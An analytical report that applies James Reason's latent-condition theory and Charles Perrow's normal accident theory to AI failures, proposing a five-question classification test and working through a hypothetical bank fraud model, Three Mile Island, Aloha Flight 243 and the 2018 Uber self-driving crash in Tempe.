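# Classifying documented AI failures as latent-condition accidents or system accidents

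## Two explanations of accidents, and what they say about AI

An AI system may cause harm because of a decision somebody made long before, or because its parts interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Safety science, the study of how accidents happen in fields such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power, has a theory for each case. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, traced accidents to earlier decisions whose effects lie dormant until something triggers them. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued that in some technologies small failures will eventually combine in ways no designer could have anticipated. Both developed their ideas in the 1980s, mostly from accidents in industrial plants and transport. Both theories apply fairly well to AI, but they lead to different advice about preventing failures.

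### Reason: weaknesses that wait for a trigger

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) divides the human failures that contribute to accidents into active and latent ones. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may stay hidden for a long time, until it combines with an operator's slip, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. Latent failures are most likely to come from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance crews, who are far from the accident in time and place. Safety researchers now more often say "latent condition", which avoids implying that anyone made a mistake. A latent-condition accident is one that is mainly explained by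 such conditions and in which somebody could have recognised them beforehand.

One of his cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. The crew sailed with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. But it was also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing hard to keep to the timetable at Dover. An unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities had left the ship trimmed nose-down. The official inquiry concluded that the people on board had inherited these defects from others.

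Reason described every productive system as having five elements, to show how a decision in an office can leave a ship's door open at sea. Decision makers set the goals and allocate money, people and time. Line managers carry out those plans in departments such as training and maintenance. The third element is the preconditions of good work, such as reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce, and the fourth is the productive activities. The fifth is defences, the safeguards that should stop a foreseeable hazard from doing harm. In an AI system, a defence can be a test, an alarm, a permission limit or a human monitor. A poor decision at the top can cause different kinds of problems at lower levels. For example, bad training policy can leave workers ignorant of the system or under undue time pressure, and either can lead to many different unsafe acts. Reason thought it was futile to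 address these acts one by one, since most are unforeseeable, and better to remove the condition that causes them.

Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without illness until stress or some outside agent triggers the disease. Accidents in well-defended systems have several causes, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Every system carries some pathogens, and the more it carries, the more likely it is that a local event will supply the last cause needed for an accident. Reason acknowledged that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would have no value if people could identify latent failures only afterwards, in relation to one particular accident.

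Reason's numbers came from the American nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes, of which 52% were human performance problems, 33% design faults and 7% manufacturing faults. At least 92% were therefore man-made, yet Reason estimated that operators initiated only about 8%. The 8% figure depends heavily on how the causes were coded. It matches the share for failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52%), so if an operator made an error because of a poor manual, the error was presumably attributed to whoever wrote the manual.

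### Perrow: failures that combine

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) opens with the example of someone who misses a job interview. A coffee pot cracks, and in the rush that follows its owner leaves home with the keys locked inside. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike removes the last way of getting to the interview. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, none of these failures caused the missed interview, because each was trivial and had a backup, and only the way they combined explains the result.

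Perrow distinguished two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that the designers had anticipated. A system accident, which he also called a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (quoted in Piccard, 2011, a *Book Review* for an Ohio University course). Both kinds begin with the failure of a part, but they differ in whether anyone had foreseen how the failures would affect one another.

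A more serious example of the second kind in the book is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck while heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked through a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas. A spark ignited the gas. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a path from the tank to the engine room, and the crew could not have known that one existed.

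Perrow called the underlying property interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. His encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), lists its sources. Parts from different steps of the process sit close together, or one component serves several others. Feedback loops and interacting controls multiply the connections. Instruments measure the state of the system only indirectly, and people only partly understand the process itself. Interactive complexity is a matter of degree. Even in the most complex systems, the great majority of interactions are planned and visible, and Perrow called these linear. Piccard estimates that perhaps 90% of interactions are linear in a risky system, compared with 99% in a safer one.

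The other property is tight coupling, the absence of slack between parts. Processes cannot wait, steps must come in one order, and only one method reaches the goal. Buffers and substitutes must be designed in, because there is no time to improvise them. A disturbance then spreads before people can understand and stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people can understand its failure, though they may be unable to stop it. System accidents are a risk in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island prompted Perrow to start work on the theory.

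Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, however seldom they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. By his own estimates, as Piccard reports them, system accidents are rare even in the nuclear industry. About a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports a year described accidents rather than lesser incidents, and perhaps 5 to 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

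### Where they agree and where they part

Neither man looked for a single root cause or was satisfied with "operator error" as an explanation. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow pointed out that operators get no credit when they break a procedure and things go well, but they are blamed when an accident follows, so the record fills up with their mistakes.

Reason also adopted part of Perrow's theory. Citing him, Reason predicted that the more complex, interactive, tightly coupled and opaque a system is, the more latent failures it will hold. Showing that an AI system was complicated and opaque is therefore not enough to classify its failure as a system accident, because Reason expected such systems to have latent-condition accidents too.

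Reason and Perrow disagreed mainly over whether anyone could have found and removed the causes of an accident beforehand. Reason granted that nobody can foresee every trigger, and that the way causes combine is often unforeseeable, but he held that people with enough access and knowledge can still find the latent failures. Perrow thought this would not help in the cases he cared about. In the purest system accident, according to *Accidents, Normal*, no one did anything seriously wrong, and the failures were small ones that every complex plant has. He also distrusted causes identified after an accident, because investigators who find conditions A and B blame them, but no one inspects the plants that had A and B and ran without trouble. If that objection holds generally, Reason's theory has the problem he himself had warned of.

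The tanker accident shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place, nobody had corrected its listed depth for seasons of low water, and somebody had tied open a key fire door. An inspector could have found any of these, so they look like latent conditions. But it is hard to imagine an inspector predicting the oil's route to the engine room, and without that route the collision would probably have caused only a leak.

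Reason and Perrow disagreed less about actual disasters than their labels suggest. Reason drew his framework from Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl, Zeebrugge and the King's Cross fire. In his entry, Perrow denies that Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) put Fukushima in the same group and reserved "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. He too would therefore expect most accidents to have preventable causes, so a long run of preventable AI failures would not refute his theory.

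The two categories are not neat opposites, because they use different criteria. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, compared them in a 2010 report, using Reason's later term "organisational accident". That term concerns how many people contributed to the event and how widely they were spread across the organisation, while Perrow's concerns how many components failed and how surprising the sequence was. A train collision at Åsta in Norway involved several organisational units, but it was not especially surprising, since it resembled a 1975 accident at Tretten and several people had warned that it might happen. Scholars still argue over how strictly to read Perrow's definition, and Nancy Leveson rejects the choice between the two categories in her STAMP model, which treats safety as a problem of control over a whole system.

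### Where causes can enter an AI system

Software is hard to place in Perrow's scheme. A 1985 review, *Normal Accidents*, in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, described computer programs as tightly coupled but linear, because they run in a predetermined order. By 2001 Perrow was listing software failures as possible additions to his risky class. The 1985 description fits a trained model even less well. People write the code that runs the model, but its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples, and nobody wrote those numbers as rules.

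Suppose a bank wants a model that catches fraudulent card payments. It must first choose a target, the quantity the model will learn to predict. The bank cannot observe fraud directly, so it uses the payments that customers reported as fraud. Any theft that went unnoticed is therefore counted as an honest payment. If the training data covers only customers who were not travelling, the model has little basis for judging payments made on a trip. During training, the model may come to rely on a pattern that held only in the years the data covers, such as a run of thefts at one chain of petrol stations. Testing should expose this, but it will not if the test payments come from the same years.

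So far, Reason's explanation fits. A person made each choice, no choice does harm until the wrong payment arrives, and a colleague could have found most of them in advance by asking the right question. Training is the partial exception, because a model can combine patterns from its data in ways that nobody chose or looked for. Perrow made a similar point about chemical plants and other processes that transform materials, where people generally know what works but sometimes do not know why.

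Deployment, when the bank starts using the model, brings more decisions. Somebody sets the score above which the bank blocks a card, and a year later somebody else extends the model to business accounts without a new test. Deployment also connects the model to other software. A blocked card might prompt a second program to lower the customer's credit limit, and a third might treat the lower limit as a sign of risk and feed it back into the fraud score. Each program works as its makers intended, but nobody designed the loop. If the loop completes in seconds, the system is also tightly coupled. Perrow's kind of accident seems to fit this stage best.

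Human monitoring comes last, and either kind of cause can arise there. The clerks who review blocked cards may have too many to read because of a staffing decision, which is a latent condition. They may also see only a score, with no sign of the loop that produced it. This is the indirect information on Perrow's list, and hiring more clerks would not fix it.

### What each explanation recommends

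If Reason's explanation fits a failure, the organisation should find the decisions behind it and change them. The bank would pick a better target, collect records from travellers, test on recent payments and hire more clerks. It might well add defences too, such as a second model to check the first.

In Perrow's view, that last step could backfire. Designers can build safety devices only for the problems they have anticipated, as the 1985 review explains, and each device adds another part that can interact with the rest. *Normal Accidents* cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that redundant components were both the main defence against a single fault disabling several parts at once and the main source of such failures. Reason conceded part of this, acknowledging that defences in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it.

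Perrow's remedy is to change the system's structure. Designers can reduce the number of connections, put slack between the parts, or divide the system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. The bank might cut the link between blocked cards and credit limits, or hold every limit change for a day while a clerk checks it. Such changes tend to reduce efficiency, which is often the reason for complexity and tight coupling. Where the possible harm is catastrophic and alternatives are cheap enough, Perrow would abandon the technology. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in that group, wanted restrictions on some marine transport and DNA research, and would tolerate and improve chemical plants, mining and air traffic control.

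Owners have a stake in which explanation prevails. Perrow observed in 1981 that they like to call an accident "discrete", meaning a single fault that somebody can correct, because this lets them keep the system running. But a company that neglected a known hazard benefits from calling the accident unforeseeable. Perrow recounts that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, took 20 months to admit that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

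## A test for telling the two kinds of accident apart

Reason's and Perrow's theories overlap enough that classifying an accident requires a procedure. The five questions below are a working test assembled for this report from both theories, though neither Reason nor Perrow proposed it.

1. Was there an earlier decision without which the harm would not have happened?
2. Could someone with access have recognised that decision as dangerous at the time, from a warning, a known practice or an available test?
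3. Did the harm need two or more faults or ordinary behaviours to combine?
4. Was that combination unforeseen, and not reasonably foreseeable?
5. Did the trouble spread faster than people could understand and stop it?

Questions 1 and 2 come from Reason. Questions 3 and 4 restate Perrow's definition of a system accident, and question 5 is about tight coupling. The words "ordinary behaviours" make the test slightly broader than Perrow's definition, which mentions only failures. Parts can cause harm together when none has failed, as the bank's card-blocking and credit-limit programs did. Leveson has criticised Perrow's theory for leaving out such cases.

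| Could someone have recognised the danger? (question 2) | Did an unforeseeable combination cause the harm? (questions 3 and 4) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Latent-condition |
| No | Yes | System |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| Unknown | Any answer | Undetermined |
| Any answer | Unknown | Undetermined |
| No | No | Neither explanation fits |

Suppose the bank's fraud model blocks the cards of thousands of travellers. If an analyst had pointed out before launch that the training data contained no travellers, this is a latent-condition accident. If the damage came from the loop between blocked cards and credit limits, and nobody had a reason to look for it, this is a system accident. If the loop multiplied the errors of a model that the analyst had already warned about, it is both. If the bank reports only "an unexpected interaction between services" in its post-mortem, an outsider cannot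 tell which kind of accident it was, and the verdict is undetermined.

The table leaves out speed because it is only supporting evidence. Perrow expected system accidents in tightly coupled systems, so a failure that happens too fast for anyone to stop fits his theory better than a slow one. But latent-condition accidents can also be fast, as when a dam bursts in minutes from a crack that an inspector reported years before.

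### Why an earlier decision proves little

Question 1 cannot separate the two explanations because almost every accident passes it. According to *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's history of Reason's accident models, Reason noted that any accident analysis is likely to turn up latent conditions, and that the deeper investigators dig, the more they will concentrate on them. Larouzee and Le Coze interpret his main contribution as the advice to detect such conditions before an accident, since finding them afterwards is easy.

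AI failures are even easier to trace to an earlier decision than failures of ships or reactors. Someone always chose the training data, the threshold and the release date, and the system would not have existed without those choices. If an earlier decision were enough to make a failure a latent-condition accident, every AI failure would be one, and the label would not distinguish between them.

The question is still worth asking, because answering it requires the investigator to name a decision. An investigator can check whether extending a fraud model to business accounts without a new test was recognisably dangerous at a given time, but can't check this for "a poor safety culture". A decision can also be recognisably dangerous without being a blunder, since the bank may have had good reasons for hiring only a few clerks.

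### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident, which started Perrow on his theory, is the best case for trying the test because safety researchers still disagree about it. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost about a third of its cooling water, and its core was severely damaged.

In a reactor of this kind, a primary loop of water carries heat out of the core, and a secondary loop uses that heat to make steam for a turbine. The trouble started in the secondary loop, where perhaps a cup of leaked water set off a false signal that stopped the pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after a routine check two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lamps that would have shown this. Pressure in the primary loop rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A lamp in the control room indicated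 that the valve had closed, because it registered only the signal to close the valve. According to the *Book Review*, these failures took thirteen seconds. The valve then leaked for 140 minutes.

The operators made the leak more serious by throttling the high-pressure pumps that were forcing cold water into the primary loop. They did this because the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes, was filling with water. Once it is full, which engineers call "going solid", a shock can break something, and the operators' procedures required them to avoid this. They had no gauge for the water level in the core and did not know it was falling.

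Perrow wrote that the accident at Three Mile Island was "not a preventable one". The individual failures were of a kind that happens in every large plant. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and its staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times. Ammonia plants, a mature technology, shut down ten or eleven times a year on average. Perrow also argued that most operator errors in such accidents are "retrospective errors", judgements that become mistakes only after someone has worked out what was happening. Operators trained for accidents with one major cause because the number of possible combinations of failures was nearly limitless.

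Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that the accident did not meet Perrow's own definition of a normal accident and that management failures readily explain it. He preferred a rival theory that traces major accidents to poor management, particularly of information. He added that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a theory of management failure does this equally well.

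Perrow's own article contains much of the best evidence for Hopkins's view. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer filling and throttled the injection pumps. The two events were virtually identical for about twenty minutes, according to Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, until a Davis-Besse operator, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9% of capacity, and its core was unharmed.

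An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox named Kelly investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with similar equipment against throttling the pumps too early. His superior, Dunn, circulated the idea. One engineer responded, but he had misunderstood it. The memo then went to the customer service division, where a manager named Karrasch said he had given it to two subordinates, neither of whom remembered seeing it. When a colleague eventually asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, Karrasch said there was no problem. The colleague was unsure which problem he meant but did not pursue it. The company sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident.

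A second warning came from Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility considering buying a similar reactor. He described in a report how the pressurizer fills, the operators fear going solid and cut back the injection, and the core loses its cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had the report in November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

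### Foreseeable by whom?

The test classifies Three Mile Island differently depending on whose knowledge counts. The operators had contradictory instrument readings, no measurement of the water in the core and no training for several failures at once. Nobody had told them about Davis-Besse. The accident was a system accident if judged by what they could have known.

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, by contrast, both had a written description of the mechanism, and Babcock & Wilcox had also sent an employee to a plant where it had happened. The relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. For them the answer to question 2 is yes, and the answer to question 4 is no, at least for the part of the combination that caused most of the damage. Nobody foresaw the closed emergency valves or the repair tag, but Perrow himself reports that people did not regard the closed valves as an important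 cause.

The utility, Metropolitan Edison, falls somewhere in between. The relief valve had already failed once in the same reactor, and the lamp that registered only the signal had been installed in response. But nobody had told the utility what happened at Davis-Besse. Devanney reports in *TMI Lessons* that the utility later sued the NRC for four billion dollars, alleging that this silence had caused the loss.

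The phrase "someone with access" in question 2 includes anyone in the organisations that built, ran or regulated the system. On that reading, Three Mile Island was a latent-condition accident. Perrow's answer was that utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and it had no reasonable way of analysing them. Karrasch insisted that the memo had been low priority, and Perrow agreed, because other safety matters looked more urgent at the time. The memo's advice was also doubtful. Some of the company's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely with water. The new instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months after the accident, and the experts revised them back towards the old ones.

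The point about volume seems weak in this case. Two engineers in different organisations had described the same specific danger, and an incident at a plant had demonstrated it. The trouble with the new instructions is a better argument, because it shows that people can recognise a hazard without knowing what operators should do about it. But there were other ways to deal with the hazard. A lamp could have shown the valve's actual position. Babcock & Wilcox could also have made the valve less critical by having the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did, as it arranged after the accident.

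Counting everyone's knowledge favours latent-condition verdicts, because the more people an investigator includes, the more likely it is that one of them predicted the accident in writing. In AI, the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the person supervising the product may have no contact with one another. A verdict should therefore name who could have recognised the danger and say whether they had any means of acting on it. If the vendor of the bank's model knew that it failed on travellers and the bank did not, the accident was preventable, but hiring more careful clerks at the bank would not have prevented it.

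### Hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias threatens question 2 more than any other. Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied disasters in the 1970s, found that unheeded warnings had always come before them. Perrow thought that investigators find such warnings partly because they are sure some exist and keep looking until something will pass for one. At Three Mile Island, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. The manufacturer later published a log of the readings that had mattered, accurate to a tenth of a second, but nobody in the control room had it during the accident.

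John Downer goes further in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), arguing that the small failures before a normal accident are no different from the countless others that a working system tolerates. If so, investigators will not find a warning signal by looking harder, because there was none before the accident.

The bias is a reason to be strict about evidence. A warning should count only if it dates from before the harm and describes roughly the mechanism that later caused it. Michelson's report meets this standard, but a general statement that AI systems can behave unexpectedly does not, because it would fit any failure. A test should count only if the people involved could have run it at the time and had some reason to. It also helps to ask how many equally alarming warnings came to nothing, though outsiders can seldom find out. These checks don't remove the bias completely, because an investigator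 who knows the outcome also knows which old memos to look for.

The opposite mistake is to call a combination unforeseeable when nobody tried to foresee it. Question 4 therefore has two parts. It is easy to establish that the bank's engineers did not expect the credit-limit loop. Whether they should have expected it depends on factors such as whether anyone had drawn a diagram of which programs read each other's output, and whether banks normally draw one.

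Reason worried that his idea would be worthless if people could find latent failures only after an accident, and question 2 applies a similar concern to each case. He also hoped for general indicators of a system's health, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count, and for evidence that they predict accidents in many kinds of system. A memo that predicted one accident does not meet this standard. Classifying many AI failures as latent-condition accidents would show that many were preventable, but it would still be unclear whether anyone can tell a dangerous AI system from a safe one through routine checks.

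### Vague concepts and rare cases

In an earlier article, *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argued that Perrow's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. He also thought that the theory covers very few accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects, and has little to offer policy.

The charge of vagueness is largely fair, and it applies to the test too, because whether an accident seems foreseeable largely depends on how finely one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that a repair tag would hang over that particular lamp on that particular morning. Every accident is unforeseeable at that level of detail, but hardly any is when the description is just "a valve stuck". Downer argues that the exact coincidence at Three Mile Island might never recur even if the same plant ran for ten thousand years, and he treats this as typical of normal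 accidents. That may be true of the tag and the closed valves, but the stuck relief valve and the throttled pumps had occurred together at Davis-Besse only eighteen months earlier.

Reason's distinction between types and tokens of failure helps with question 4. Poor training is a type, and one operator's ignorance of one procedure is a token of it. A sensible level of description is the most general one at which somebody could have done something useful. "A stuck valve misleads operators into cutting off the cooling" meets that standard, because a designer can guard against it without predicting the tag. Two careful people may still disagree about which level is right.

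Downer defends Perrow by treating the normal accident as an ideal type, a pure case that real accidents resemble to varying degrees, so disputes over particular accidents do not discredit the concept. This defence is reasonable, but it is not much help in classifying a particular failure. His reply on policy is better, because a government might well want to know that some accidents are unavoidable.

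Perrow agreed that system accidents are rare. They can still matter, especially if they include catastrophes, but their rarity means that classifying a failure as one should require more evidence. If the great majority of accidents have some other explanation, a borderline case probably does too, and a company's statement that its failure was a surprise is not enough to show otherwise. System accidents may be more common in AI than in nuclear power, but that conclusion requires evidence from the cases.

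### Accidents that fit neither explanation

Perrow's 1981 article contrasts the normal accident with three other kinds, which he called "unique", "discrete" and "calculated risk". None of them matches Reason's description of a hidden weakness that somebody overlooked.

A unique accident comes from an event so freakish that no reasonable precaution would help, such as both pilots of an airliner having heart attacks at once. For such an accident, the answer to both of the test's main questions is no. A claim that an accident was unique still needs checking. A military bomber once crashed about two miles from a nuclear plant in Michigan while flying straight towards it. A direct hit would have looked like a freak event, even though pilots from the nearby base routinely flew over the plant despite warnings not to.

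In a discrete accident, there is a single fault and the rest of the system responds as its designers planned. Owners like to report accidents as this kind. Babcock & Wilcox described Three Mile Island as one failed valve followed by operators who did not follow procedure. An AI company has a discrete accident when a server crashes and its customers wait a minute for the backup. A discrete accident is classified as latent-condition if somebody could have recognised that the part was dangerous. Otherwise, it is a simple part failure with little more to explain.

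A calculated-risk accident results from a danger that somebody knew about and decided to accept. In 1973, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American nuclear regulator, ruled that a backup system for emergency shutdown was prohibitively expensive, so it did not require one in existing plants or those it would license over the next four years. Perrow admitted that this category was messy. It could include every known risk, because people in some sense calculate all of them, or it could include nothing, because nobody can calculate the unknown risks of a complex system.

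The test correctly classes most calculated risks as latent-condition accidents, since somebody recognised the danger, but this classification can lead to the wrong remedy. If the bank launched its model knowing that it would wrongly block one card in 200, searching for hidden weaknesses would waste time. The bank should instead ask whether the benefit justified the risk, and whether the people who accepted the risk were the ones who would bear it. Any evidence that someone knowingly accepted the risk should appear alongside the classification.

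The most important addition is Downer's category of the epistemic accident, which is caused by a reasonable but false belief about a technology. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Straps divided the metal skin into ten-inch panels, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and release the air safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew tiny cracks form around rivet holes as metal ages, but they believed none could grow past 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack.

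Boeing had tested its beliefs by driving fifteen-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, because it expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine. The panels flapped open as planned. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new, well glued and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, had poorly bonded panels and had spent its life in warm, salty air. No manufacturer could test every combination of age, climate and workmanship, so the engineers had to judge which differences mattered, using the same theory that the tests were supposed to check.

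Under the five questions, Flight 243 involved earlier decisions that nobody had good grounds to recognise as dangerous. It is less clear whether it involved a combination, since salt water, weak glue and fatigue all contributed. Downer treats it as the failure of one structural element from a known cause, which would make it a component failure accident in Perrow's terms. The engineers were wrong about how one part behaves, whereas in a system accident they understand the parts but are surprised by how they interact.

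Not everyone accepts this account. The official investigation blamed deficient maintenance at Aloha, while the airline said it had complied with all the relevant rules. Downer concedes that readers may prefer a more conventional explanation, but says his argument does not depend on this case. He argues that if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, and false beliefs sometimes cause accidents, then epistemic accidents must exist. That seems right, but it does not show that any particular accident was epistemic. He also recognizes that people could use the idea to escape blame. The label should therefore apply only when the false belief had serious support at the time. By contrast, when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* called it a simple and preventable manufacturing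 or maintenance error.

Epistemic accidents should be more common in new technologies, because engineers have less experience with them. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials partly because they would lose the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. AI developers change their designs much faster than aircraft makers do, so they should expect some epistemic accidents. For example, a developer might wrongly believe, on good evidence, that a model which behaves well in testing will behave well in use.

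Accidents caused by a false belief are also likely to recur until somebody finds it. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because stress concentrated at the corners of their square windows. Investigators could not work out the cause from the first crash because the wreckage was under water. A false belief about a widely used AI model could do harm in many places at once, because every copy of the model shares the same flaw. So if unrelated products built on one model keep failing in the same way, a false belief about the model is a more likely explanation than a chance combination of parts.

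## A known risk without adequate defences: the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators could reconstruct the crash in unusual detail because they had the car's data, camera recordings from inside and outside the car, and interviews with Uber's staff.

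The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previously recorded positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

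Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that these pedestrians would cross only from their measured movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

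| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
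| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software did not predict until the last moment that she would walk into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, the car no longer had room to do so, and the software registered an emergency.

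ATG defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back any response for one second, which ATG called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the second began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within ATG's limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

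The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the earlier failure to predict Herzberg's path. By the time the software registered the emergency, the car could not avoid a collision within ATG's braking limits, so without the delay it would only have sounded the alarm and begun slowing gradually a second earlier. Even if ATG had allowed hard braking to soften an impact, under its limits the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is only moderately strong evidence,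 because ATG ran the simulation itself and had made other changes too.

### Decisions made before the trip

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. ATG, with Volvo's cooperation, had arranged for them to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB gives no date for this decision but says ATG made it because the Volvo's radars and ATG's used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no way of ranking commands from two sources.

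Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. By the time ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it had also resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

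In September and October 2017, ATG cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat, recording unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, and having one person per car let the company run more cars. But the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot a hazard or object to phone use.

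Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 ATG caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. That operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

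ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no safety management system (an organised way of finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work). The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

Arizona did little to make up for this. An executive order of August 2015 required only that somebody inside or outside the vehicle be able to direct its movement if necessary. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required a written statement of compliance, but only for cars with nobody inside, so ATG did not have to submit one. California, by contrast, required a permit before any testing. Federal guidance invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. Under Leveson's STAMP, all these gaps would count as missing control at different levels of one system, from the brakes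 up to the state government.

### The operator, and the order of the causes

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

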